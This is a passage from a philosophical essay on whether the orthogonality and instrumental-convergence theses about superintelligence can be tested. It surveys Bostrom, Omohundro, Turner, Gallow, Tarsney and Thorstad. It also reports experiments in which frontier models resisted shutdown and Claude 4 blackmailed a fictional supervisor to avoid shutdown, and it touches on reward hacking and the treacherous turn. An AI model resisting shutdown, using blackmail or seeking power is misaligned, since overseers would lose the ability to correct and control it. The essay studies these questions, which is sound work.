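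Both views have considerable support among specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is). Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65% of these specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two answers were independent, about 27% would have given both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the overlap smaller.

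Bostrom has three replies, none of which requires moral realism to be false. First, an agent's other desires might override whatever its moral beliefs made it want. Danaher expects a staunch realist to object that moral beliefs are the ones most likely to do the overriding. Second, an agent might be extremely intelligent without acquiring the motivating beliefs. Danaher finds this harder to defeat, since it requires only that intelligence need not bring beliefs of that kind, not that a superintelligence would lack true beliefs. Third, someone might build a system so alien that it had nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires. Danaher finds such a system hard to imagine but possible.

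The definition of intelligence is also important here. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says that the man could still be excellent at planning, and planning is what he means by intelligence. In the same way, an agent might plan perfectly and lack whatever faculty it needs to understand moral facts. (Müller and Cannon object that the case for AI risk needs a broader sense of "intelligence" elsewhere.)

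Dung grants the objector the strong form of internalism, on which nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without feeling any motivation to do it. Philosophers who hold this view know that some people can write excellent ethics papers and be completely unmoved by their own conclusions, but they say that such people aren't making genuine moral judgements. They would say the same of a superintelligence that declared killing wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips. So even strong internalism doesn't rule out such a machine.

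I think this reply succeeds against arguments from the meaning of "moral judgement", which leaves critics with a harder task. According to Dung, refuting the thesis would require showing that an agent must have certain final goals in order to have, or to learn, certain problem-solving abilities. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested something in this direction, based partly on evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths. His hypothesis is that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to moral considerations develop together, and that removing one would damage the other. Psychologists and AI researchers can investigate this. But Railton doesn't claim that every superintelligence would have to be moral, and even if the two sensitivities tend to develop together, there could be exceptions.

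### What training tends to produce

Which goals AI systems are likely to have is an empirical question, separate from the orthogonality thesis. The answer depends on the methods people use to build the systems, and it could be reassuring even if the thesis is true. Bostrom himself says in the 2012 paper that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, than one with a human-like set of values.

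People often confuse the two claims. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* reports two very small polls of readers about what the thesis implies. In the first, 14 of 16 chose the answer that there is no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In the second, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The paper acknowledges that some people may have taken "no relationship" to mean "no strict logical implication". But the name "orthogonality" encourages the mistake, since statisticians sometimes use the word for uncorrelated variables. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the point more carefully, saying that training a very intelligent system "doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goals".

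Critics can make the same mistake. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values, whereas what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. This may well be true of organisms, and Bostrom agrees that an evolved alien would probably care about food, injury and its offspring, but he claims that an artificial mind *need* not. Even if evolution always ties intelligence to certain values, that doesn't show that every other process must do so.

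Current language models mostly provide evidence about tendencies. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), researchers took a model trained to be helpful but not safe and gave it safety training in just two areas, harassment and illegal activity. The model then behaved better across a broad range of safety categories, including ones the researchers had removed from the training data. They take this as evidence that a model learns to simulate many characters in its first round of training, and that later training selects and refines one of them. If so, a modest amount of good training may produce a broadly good character.

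However, the training methods did not all generalise equally well. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) studies a related effect, in which training a model to follow one value changes how far it follows others. This may make it harder to give a model an arbitrary combination of values. But the orthogonality thesis is about how values relate to intelligence, not how they relate to one another.

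All of this is weak evidence about whether a sand-counting superintelligence is possible, because a polite chatbot is about equally likely to exist either way (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). The safety experiment does illustrate the thesis on a small scale, since the researchers gave one model different values, presumably without changing its general abilities much. Someone who believes in convergence can reply that it begins only at much higher levels of intelligence.

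Reinforcement learning offers a more direct test. Dung points out that engineers can train a system to become excellent at maximising more or less any reward, as long as the reward isn't too rare. Some video-game systems have found a loophole that earned them points for going round in circles, and exploited it with great skill. Dung leaves open whether this would also hold for the wide range of complex abilities that a superintelligence would have. If researchers repeatedly found that only a narrow family of rewards could produce broad competence, whatever else they changed, that would be evidence for Incompleteness. A commenter on *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* calls the practical version of the thesis "obviously false", because some pairs of intelligence and goal are much easier to build than others. The commenter is surely right, but this refutes only a claim that Bostrom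 says in a footnote he isn't making.

### Superintelligence and what it is made of

The books also claim that superintelligence is possible. This claim is simpler than orthogonality because a single superintelligence would prove it. The orthogonality thesis depends on the weaker claim that human-level AI is possible. Armstrong notes that the thesis would otherwise have no useful content.

Tegmark's main argument that AI is possible is that intelligence does not depend on its material. In *Substrate-Independence*, an essay for the website Edge, Tegmark (2017) compares intelligence to a wave. To calculate how sound fades with distance or bends through a doorway, a physicist needs to know its speed but not what air is made of. Similarly, Alan Turing proved that many kinds of machine can perform exactly the same computations, which is why engineers have been able to replace the parts of computers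 repeatedly without changing the software. Tegmark concludes that "intelligence doesn't require flesh, blood or carbon atoms". The essay ends with the slogan "Matter doesn't matter", which also appears in *Life 3.0*, according to the study guide SuperSummary.

Tegmark's claim about computation applies only to matter that can be arranged into logic gates, connected neurons or some other building block of universal computation. With that condition, the claim is a theorem, and no experiment will refute it. Only the assumption that intelligence is a kind of computation could turn out to be false. Armstrong supports it by arguing that every known law of nature is algorithmic, allowing for chance, so we can regard human beings as algorithms too. His argument would fail if neuroscientists discovered that thinking relies on a physical process that no computer could simulate, even approximately. Each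 ability that computers acquire makes such a discovery less likely. Tegmark's examples in 2017 included playing Go, translation and driving, and the list has grown a lot since.

Tegmark also suspects that consciousness is independent of its material, but he argues only that this follows if consciousness is the way information feels when it is processed in certain ways. This claim would be much harder to test, and the argument that superintelligence is possible doesn't need it, because a machine could outperform us at everything without feeling anything.

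Turing's theorem puts no limit on the time or resources a computation needs, so it doesn't show that anyone could run a superintelligence in practice. In *Prometheus Wired*, a review of *Life 3.0*, Impett complains that Tegmark dismisses the practical difficulties of building one and treats the laws of physics as the only limit. The complaint is reasonable, since Tegmark wants readers to plan for such machines, but practical difficulties can't show that the machines are impossible. To show that, a critic would need a physical law that limits intelligence to roughly the human level, and nobody has found one.

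## What would count against instrumental convergence?

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different goals need many of the same things to achieve them. Bostrom thinks people could therefore predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour, even if it could have almost any final goal. A machine that counts the sand on Boracay and a machine that calculates the digits of pi would both benefit from more computers, and neither could carry on if someone switched it off. Much of Bostrom's warning depends on this thesis, because it means a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could have reason to take resources that people need and to get rid of people who might interfere.

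In his 2012 statement of the thesis, Bostrom claims that getting certain things would "increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different final goals and in many different circumstances. From their usefulness he infers that these things "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". In a looser sentence just before this, he writes "almost any intelligent agent". The version in *Superintelligence*, which Gallow quotes in *Instrumental Divergence*, instead refers to "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". None of these phrases comes with a number, so finding ten agents with no interest in resources would not contradict any of them.

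### Five goals and their exceptions

Bostrom lists five instrumental goals: self-preservation, goal-content integrity, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. He allows exceptions to all of them.

An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Bostrom claims this only "to some degree" and for "a fairly wide range of conditions". A software agent can also make exact copies of itself, so it might not mind losing any one copy.

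Goal-content integrity means keeping the same final goals. An agent that wants paperclips should expect fewer of them if it stops wanting them, so it has a reason to prevent that change. But an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or change its goals because others have preferences about them. It might want to become a different sort of agent, such as a compassionate one. It might also discard part of a goal if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth.

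Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has, because by then it no longer has that goal. This may show that dropping a goal isn't irrational, but agents might still resist changes to their goals. An agent that wants paperclips this morning, and learns that someone plans to change its goals this afternoon, can see that the change would mean fewer paperclips.

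Cognitive enhancement helps an agent make better decisions, but it has costs, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need it. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt. Its larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. (He says one can sometimes observe something similar in academics who get tenure.)

Bostrom uses "technological perfection" to mean finding more efficient ways to turn what an agent has into what it wants. Here too the agent must consider the time and resources needed to develop a technology and learn to use it. Even a superintelligence with no rivals might not develop a technology because it had no use for it, had committed itself not to, or feared that the technology would threaten the superintelligence's stability.

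Matter and energy can serve almost any goal, even a modest one. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use spare resources to check the count repeatedly, as long as checking used up nothing it valued. The exceptions are agents with no easy way to get resources and latecomers whose competitors have already taken everything. Bostrom adds that rivalry between superintelligences complicates this in ways nobody fully understands.

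These exceptions make the thesis more believable but harder to test. Most of them, though, are conditions that an observer can check without looking at the agent's behaviour, such as whether it had rivals or good advice. Bostrom also says that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons. If engineers built a series of ever more capable agents in similar circumstances, and each took less interest in the five goals than the one before, that would count against his view. He doesn't claim to predict particular actions, since a superintelligence might pursue the same goals in ways that would never occur to us.

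### Omohundro's "unless"

Omohundro's basic drives rest on the same idea as Bostrom's five goals. One of Omohundro's examples, which Armstrong and colleagues discuss, is a superintelligent chess computer programmed only to play well. That goal would give it reasons to improve itself, protect itself and its goal, and eventually acquire resources and power.

Omohundro's definition is in one way bolder than Bostrom's thesis. Omohundro says the drives "will be present" in any advanced system "unless explicitly counteracted", while Bostrom speaks only of many agents. Bostrom also avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge of the kind people feel and sometimes resist.

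Suppose the chess computer lets its owner switch it off in the middle of a game it is winning. This doesn't refute Omohundro, because he says the drives will be present unless "explicitly counteracted", and the manufacturer may have trained the machine to accept being switched off. But the owner can check that explanation, because people who counteract something on purpose usually leave traces. The manufacturer should have a record of the training, and its engineers could build a second machine without that training. If the second machine also lets its owner switch it off, the explanation fails, and Omohundro needs a better one.

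The exception for tendencies that have been counteracted would make the thesis untestable if its defenders inferred from a system's good behaviour alone that something had counteracted them.

Another danger is stretching "counteracted" to cover ordinary training. Companies train their chat models to be helpful and harmless before releasing them. If that counts, there may be hardly any machines outside laboratories whose drives have not been counteracted, and the thesis could be true but have little bearing on the machines people use. A more useful question would then be how much counteracting a drive needs. Omohundro's definition covers both a tendency that disappears after one sentence of instruction and one that survives years of effort, but only the second is much of a threat.

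### Could, would, and how far

Armstrong and colleagues divide Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that an AI of a generic design *could* end up with these drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. They consider the weak claim, which is a possibility thesis, nearly certain. Each step that takes the chess computer from playing chess to acquiring power also makes it better at chess, so the whole sequence is consistent with its programming. A single machine that developed these drives in this way would prove the weak claim. Refuting it would take an argument that something prevents every such design from developing them.

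They treat human beings as possible counterexamples to the strong claim. If an AI could have any motivation a human has, people ought to show the drives too. But many people reject high-powered careers, and few make much effort to become more rational. The Puritan John Cotton warned that learning and wit made people fitter to act for Satan. Defenders of the strong claim must assume either that superintelligent machines would have different motivations from many humans, or that those humans would develop the drives if they became superintelligent.

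Omohundro also expected machines to turn themselves into perfectly consistent maximisers, because anyone who spots an inconsistency in an agent's choices can exploit it. Armstrong and colleagues reply that people are inconsistent and are sometimes exploited, as when they buy an extended warranty, but they don't lose everything they own. A machine might face equally mild pressure to become consistent, except in a fiercely competitive environment.

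They suggest that Omohundro can also be read as describing simplified agents, as supply and demand curves describe simplified shoppers. On this reading, a machine without the drives wouldn't refute the model, but its designers would have to explain why it departs from it. The model would fail only if it never helped them predict anything.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides Bostrom's thesis more finely, into three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that several things would make an agent's final goals more likely to be achieved, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

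Thorstad, a philosopher, illustrates the gaps with money. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law also matter to Thorstad. Most people want some money, far fewer would do serious harm to get it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI, including Joe Carlsmith's six-premise version, depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

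Goal Realization is a claim about what helps agents achieve their goals, so researchers could test it by providing that help. They might set AI agents a hundred very different tasks, give half the agents extra computing time or protection from interruption, and compare the results. If the extras helped with only a handful of tasks, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Such a result is hard to imagine for self-preservation because, as Tarsney puts it, following *Human Compatible*, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

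Some versions of Goal Realization are hard to dispute only because they are trivial. Gallow points out that if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and at no cost, it is bound to be useful, but so are free birthday candles, and nobody would conclude from this that superintelligent machines will carry them. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what "promoting" a goal means, and that the existing accounts do not support the dangerous form of convergence.

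Goal Pursuit is about what agents do, so the evidence against it would be agents that could benefit from resources or protection but mostly don't try to get them. One such agent would not refute it, because the claim is only that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue these things. A low rate of pursuit across many agents would count against it, but only a very low rate could reasonably be called a refutation.

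Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the hardest to test. The best evidence against it would be several agents that could disempower humanity but didn't. Until agents have that ability, the evidence has to be indirect, such as whether today's systems stop when they have enough, and whether their other values restrain them when breaking a rule would help. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its cancer research, as in Russell's example, and it refused on moral grounds. This is some evidence that such systems won't do whatever it takes to carry out an instruction, though what a system says it would do may differ from what it does.

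### Shuffling the rewards

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) used mathematics to investigate whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power, or whether people who expect this are projecting human instincts onto machines. In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects the reward that a reward function assigns to each. An optimal policy is the best way to behave given those rewards. They asked what optimal policies look like for *most* reward functions.

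In a small example of this counting, an agent must choose one of three states, "shut down", "A" or "B", and stay there forever. The states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, but we don't know which has which, so there are six possible assignments.

| Shut down | A | B | Best state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | B |
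| 1 | 2 | 3 | B |

Staying on, in A or B, is best in four of the six rows. The proof of the general result works by swapping rewards. In any row where shutting down is best, exchanging its reward with the reward for A makes A best. This pairs each row where shutting down is best with one where staying on is best, so shutting down can never be best in more rows than staying on. The two remaining rows, where B is best, give staying on its majority.

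With a thousand other states instead of two, staying on would be best in 1,000 of every 1,001 cases. Turner and colleagues use Pac-Man as an example. Once the ghosts catch a player, the player is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Staying alive is therefore best under most ways of assigning rewards, most of which look nothing like the game's own scoring.

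"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state, roughly, as the reward an agent starting there could obtain, averaged across the goals it might have. Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2, but an agent that can choose the better of two can expect 2/3. The claim in the title isn't true by definition, because in one of the paper's examples the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of randomly chosen reward functions.

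Observation can show that a theorem's assumptions don't fit real machines, though it can't refute the theorem itself. Turner and colleagues say that most real tasks don't let an agent see everything, that learned behaviour is rarely optimal, and that designers usually try to choose a good reward function instead of a random one. They expect their main conclusions to generalise, but say they have not proved that superintelligent agents would seek power.

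One of Thorstad's replies changes the example by replacing "shut down" with a region of five harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. In each of these states the machine only counts sheep. It can move freely among the five but can never leave them. There are now seven states, and the highest reward is equally likely to be in any of them, so Dreamland contains the best state in 5 cases out of 7. By the same counting as before, most agents would now choose to count sheep for ever.

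If counting states is a good guide to what agents will do, engineers can remove the danger by adding a Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see that all five Dreamland states are much the same and value them alike, then counting states was always a poor guide, and the four rows out of six are weak evidence about what agents will do. A defender can answer that A and B stand for futures that really are different, while the Dreamland states are just five ways of counting sheep. That seems right, but the argument then depends on a judgement about which futures an agent would care to distinguish, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

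Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any actual agent by shuffling rewards. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make Thorstad a robber. Adding blackmail and murder as options greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour crime, but it doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit a crime, because people don't acquire their values by shuffling.

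So the counting argument depends on the assumption that training leaves an agent's goals more or less to chance. In a later theorem, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar explicitly make an assumption of this kind, that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that would have produced perfect behaviour in training. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never seen an albino snake before.

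Researchers can measure how far good behaviour carries over to new situations. If it carried over poorly, the shuffle would be a better model of training. In the safety experiment, training a language model on harassment and illegal activity also improved its behaviour in other areas. This is evidence against the shuffle, at least for language models.

### How much the thesis predicts

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that the desires of an imaginary superintelligence called Sia would be random, and asks what follows. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow will not try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, Sia might benefit from a better mind or more resources without having any reason to pursue them. If all she wants is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, redesigning her own mind first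 would delay the milk.

Gallow proves that in any single decision, Sia, an agent with random desires, is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. When there are three or more options, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. In Gallow's example, three options that differ in this respect have probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow also finds biases towards preserving Sia's desires, as Bostrom predicted, and towards options that give Sia more choices later. There is no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. Gallow concludes that these biases support Bostrom's warning weakly at best.

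The result about pairs of options does not rule out instrumental convergence. Suppose Sia has ten possible plans. One is to stay at home, and the other nine all begin with earning money, which she spends differently in each. If each plan is equally likely to be her favourite, no plan is better than any other on average, but there is a 90% chance that her favourite begins with earning money. That is a kind of instrumental convergence, and it is close to Gallow's bias towards having more choices later. But whether resources open up more choices depends on the situation. Thorstad, drawing on Gallow, notes that disempowering humanity might remove some choices, since it would leave fewer agents to deal with.

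Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* is more favourable to Bostrom. Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence. When an agent with random goals chooses between two positions, it may be at least as likely to choose the one with more power as the other, strictly more likely to choose it, or practically certain to choose it. If one position offers everything the other does and something extra, the agent is strictly more likely to choose it. If the addition expands the agent's options in every direction, as a general-purpose resource such as money might, the agent is practically certain to choose that position.

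Survival fits this pattern quite well, because a destroyed agent can only do nothing, while a surviving agent has that option and others.

Real choices usually involve giving something up, and Tarsney proves that in such cases no complete ranking of positions by power predicts what an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. For example, if there are three possible outcomes, one position might let the agent rule out any one of them, leaving a 50% chance of each of the others. Another might let it raise any one outcome to 60%, leaving the others at 20% each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first position, because it can be certain of avoiding the disaster instead of 80% likely to. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, because it can give that outcome a 60% chance instead of 50%. Unless we know which sort of agent we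 face, we can't say which position offers more power in a sense that predicts its choice.

The problem mostly disappears for an agent that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome it chooses. Every such agent would do at least as well with absolute power as without it, and near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the thesis would be a good guide to the behavior of superintelligent agents if they had a real chance of dominating the world, unless their prospects were already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to try. In a world of many agents of similar strength, the thesis might predict little.

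Evidence from existing systems is hard to interpret. None of them is in a position to dominate the world, so their restraint may come from lack of opportunity. Bostrom described a more worrying version of this problem, the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so.

### Counting across agents, goals and situations

The thesis concerns wide ranges of agents, goals and situations, so the most direct evidence for or against it is how often agents pursue these instrumental goals across all three. One dramatic failure can prove Armstrong and colleagues' weak claim, but it doesn't show much about what usually happens.

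Suppose one researcher predicts that 60% of agents will resist shutdown if they haven't been trained to accept it, and another predicts 10%. They test ten such agents with ten different goals, and two resist. If the agents are independent, this result is about 18 times as probable under the 10% forecast as under the 60% forecast. Ten models from one company, trained in similar ways on similar data, would provide less evidence than ten independent agents.

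The nearest thing to such a study is a test of thirteen leading models by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The researchers asked each model to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned it that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it answered further problems anyway. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

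An instruction to allow the shutdown lowered this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2% when the researchers told it that this instruction took priority over any other. So the behaviour looks like a tendency in Omohundro's sense, and for most models it was easy to counteract.

It is less clear that the models were trying to preserve themselves. The researchers had told them to finish a task, and they may have treated the shutdown as an obstacle. A team at Google DeepMind tested three leading models and found that resistance vanished when the team explained how the models should shut themselves down, and also when it told them that a more capable system would replace them. An agent that valued its own survival should have resisted more when told it would be replaced, but one that only wanted the problems solved might welcome a better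 successor and, by Bostrom's argument, would have no reason to object.

Thorstad thinks the study is some evidence of shutdown resistance in current systems and very little evidence about resistance when the stakes are catastrophic. It used one kind of task, in which nothing harmful was at stake, and most of the stubborn resistance came from a single model. Thorstad's assessment seems fair. The study varied the agents and instructions but hardly varied the goals, so it provides little evidence about a *wide range* of goals.

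Thorstad also describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This is some evidence for Goal Pursuit, because the model acted to avoid being shut down. It also bears on the step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because other values hold the agent back in Thorstad's bank example, but here they did not prevent blackmail. Still, blackmailing one fictional person is far from disempowering humanity, and a single case can't show what usually happens. Researchers would learn more about convergence by giving the same opportunity to many agents with different jobs, such as doing accounts or booking travel, and counting how many made threats.

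## Can claims about superintelligence be tested before it exists?

Instrumental convergence is a claim about many kinds of agent, so researchers can already gather evidence about it by counting how often AI agents resist shutdown. The gravest warnings in the four books concern a machine that nobody has built, but they can still be tested indirectly, like the claim that the cellar beside the low river will probably flood at two metres. Someone can check the cellar before any flood by looking for cracks in the wall, throwing a bucket of water against it, or asking how the neighbours' cellars fared. The results wouldn't refute the claim, but they could make it a good deal more or less probable.

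### Six conditional claims

| If | then probably | Author |
|---|---|---|
| machines reach human level | a superintelligence follows soon, perhaps explosively | Bostrom |
| somebody builds a superintelligence | the first one gains a decisive advantage over everyone else | Bostrom |
| somebody builds a superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it | the result is a catastrophe | Bostrom |
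| a capable enough machine has a fixed objective that differs from what people want | it defeats their attempts to correct it | Russell |
| an AI understands language as well as an adult | it can do everything else people can do, or is very close | Bostrom |
| a machine's goals conflict with ours and it is too weak to get its way | it behaves well until it is strong enough | Bostrom |

The authors' own wording is sometimes weaker than "probably" and sometimes stronger. On the first claim, Brundage quotes a passage in which Bostrom writes that human-level machine intelligence "may perhaps fairly soon thereafter result in superintelligence". Almost nothing could count against a sentence that contains both "may" and "perhaps". Bostrom sounds surer elsewhere about the takeoff, which is the climb from human level to superintelligence. He writes that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded", which is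 how people usually describe the less likely possibility. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports that Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days and moderate if it takes months or years, and that he thinks it highly likely to be one or the other. That claim is testable, because if machines reached human level and superintelligence took another fifty years, Bostrom would have been wrong about something he thought highly likely.

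On the second claim, Brundage reads Bostrom as arguing that a single project *might* get far enough ahead to achieve its goals on a global scale. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads him as arguing that some superintelligent agent is *likely* to acquire a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that no power on Earth could stop it doing as it pleased. If ten equally matched superintelligences arrived together, that would be strong evidence against the "likely" claim but very weak evidence against the "might" claim.

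The third claim has a second condition nested inside the first, that nobody takes enough care. This is what "default" means in the title of the relevant chapter of *Superintelligence*, "Is the default outcome doom?" A superintelligence that did no harm after years of successful safety work would therefore not count against Bostrom. As with Omohundro's "unless explicitly counteracted", people would need to agree beforehand on what counts as enough care.

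The words "capable enough" are a similar weak spot in Russell's claim. If engineers easily correct a machine that has a bad objective, a defender can reply that it was not capable enough to resist. That reply is fair only if the defender has already said what counts as capable enough, such as being able to plan weeks ahead and knowing that its makers can change it.

### An "if" that never comes true

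In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. Logicians call this the material conditional. Nobody built a superintelligence in 1990, so "if somebody built a superintelligence in 1990, the Moon turned to cheese" is true, and so is the same sentence ending in "the Moon stayed as it was". Read this way, Bostrom's warning would be true in any world that never builds a superintelligence, and so would the promise that superintelligence brings paradise.

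The books must therefore mean that a catastrophe (B) is probable given that somebody builds a superintelligence (A). The probability of B given A is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability that A happens. Bostrom pictures probability as sand spread over a sheet of paper. In that picture, we look only at the patches where somebody builds a superintelligence and ask what share of their sand lies where a catastrophe follows.

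The two readings can have very different probabilities. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that anybody will build a superintelligence this century, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do. The material conditional is false only if a superintelligence is built and no catastrophe follows, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. So this person should be 92% confident in the material conditional while thinking that a superintelligence would probably not lead to catastrophe. Someone who thought a superintelligence would almost certainly never be built would have to be even more confident in the material conditional.

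This is why Etzioni's survey about dates could not refute Bostrom's warning. A later arrival would make superintelligence less likely this century, but it need not change the probability of catastrophe if superintelligence does arrive this century. Evidence against the warning has to bear on whether superintelligence would lead to catastrophe.

### Four ways to test the link

The simplest way to test a claim of the form "if A, then B" is to wait for A and see whether B follows. This could work quite well for the claim that superintelligence soon follows human-level machines, provided people can agree on when machines reached human level. It works badly for claims about catastrophe, because the result would come too late to use, and after an extinction nobody would be left to observe it.

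A second method is to test a weaker version of A that has already happened. Engineers have often given machines a wrong objective, as with the video-game systems that went round in circles to collect points, and have had no trouble correcting them. This is only weak evidence against Russell's claim, because those systems didn't know that anybody could correct them. A series of cases would be better evidence. If engineers found bad objectives harder to correct in each more capable generation of machines, Russell's claim would gain support even if every attempt had succeeded. The claim would lose support if correction stayed equally easy while the machines learned to plan and came to understand their own situation.

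The third method is to test the mechanism that is supposed to connect A to B. Russell's mechanism is a case of instrumental convergence, since the machine has a reason to protect itself and its objective. The shutdown experiments on o3, Grok 4 and other models test whether machines act on such a reason. Russell's proposed remedy, making the machine uncertain about what people want, suggests another experiment. Such a machine should accept correction because the correction gives it information about what people want. Engineers could build pairs of similar machines, one with a fixed objective and one with this uncertainty, and try to correct both. If the uncertain machines resisted correction as often as the others, Russell would have reason to doubt the remedy and the diagnosis.

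The last method is to find a rival theory that accepts A but predicts something other than B. Brundage describes two rivals to Bostrom's account of what follows human-level machines. Hanson thinks that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks by using many good mental modules. On this view, "there's no one place to improve it" and no project could improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested in 2015 that research might hit a "wall" of exponentially growing complexity that human intelligence may face too. Computers might then become as smart as people, with quicker access to knowledge, but no smarter.

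Both rival accounts allow for very capable machines, so evidence about what happens near human level helps us choose between them and Bostrom's, but arguments about when such machines will arrive don't. An AI proving theorems that the best mathematicians have tried and failed to prove is evidence against a limit at human level in mathematics, though the limit could still be higher, or lower in other subjects.

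### The claim about language

Bostrom's claim about language is the best of the six to work through in full, because it is the only one whose condition has arguably been met. Eden quotes his claim that if somebody created an AI that understood natural language as well as a human adult, they would "in all likelihood" either have created an AI that could do everything else human intelligence can do, or be "but a very short step from such a general capability". Bostrom was treating language as what computer scientists call an AI-complete problem, one about as hard as building a machine with human-level intelligence in general. This is a reasonable idea, since people can use language to discuss anything they know.

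In April 2026 Eden judged the claim "a little wide of the mark". Eden wrote that computers could now mostly interpret natural language, whatever one means by "understand", but that this had not led to general intelligence or to faster progress in art and science.

Whether Eden is right depends first on when the antecedent came true, if it has. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, could already summarise a contract or explain a joke. Someone who counts that as adult understanding has had more than three and a half years to watch for the rest of the claim to come true. Someone who thinks adult understanding also requires following a long argument, or noticing when a question makes no sense, might date the antecedent to 2025 or 2026, or deny that it has come true at all. Bostrom gave no test for adult understanding, so nobody can settle this from the book.

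The first half of the prediction, that the builders would *already* have an AI that could do everything else, is false if the prediction's condition was met in 2023, and hard to defend for the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, measured how well the company's coding agents do work that its own researchers give them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours they completed 35%, up from 13%. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks in writing inference code, the software that runs a finished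 model.

OpenAI's mix of tasks changed during the year, so part of the rise in these numbers may come from researchers choosing better what to delegate. Few adults could do any of these tasks, and a typical adult fails at nearly all of the things "human intelligence can do", since no single person does them all. Still, OpenAI employs people who can write inference code, and its agents usually could not replace them at that work. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed also criticised the agents' judgement about research.

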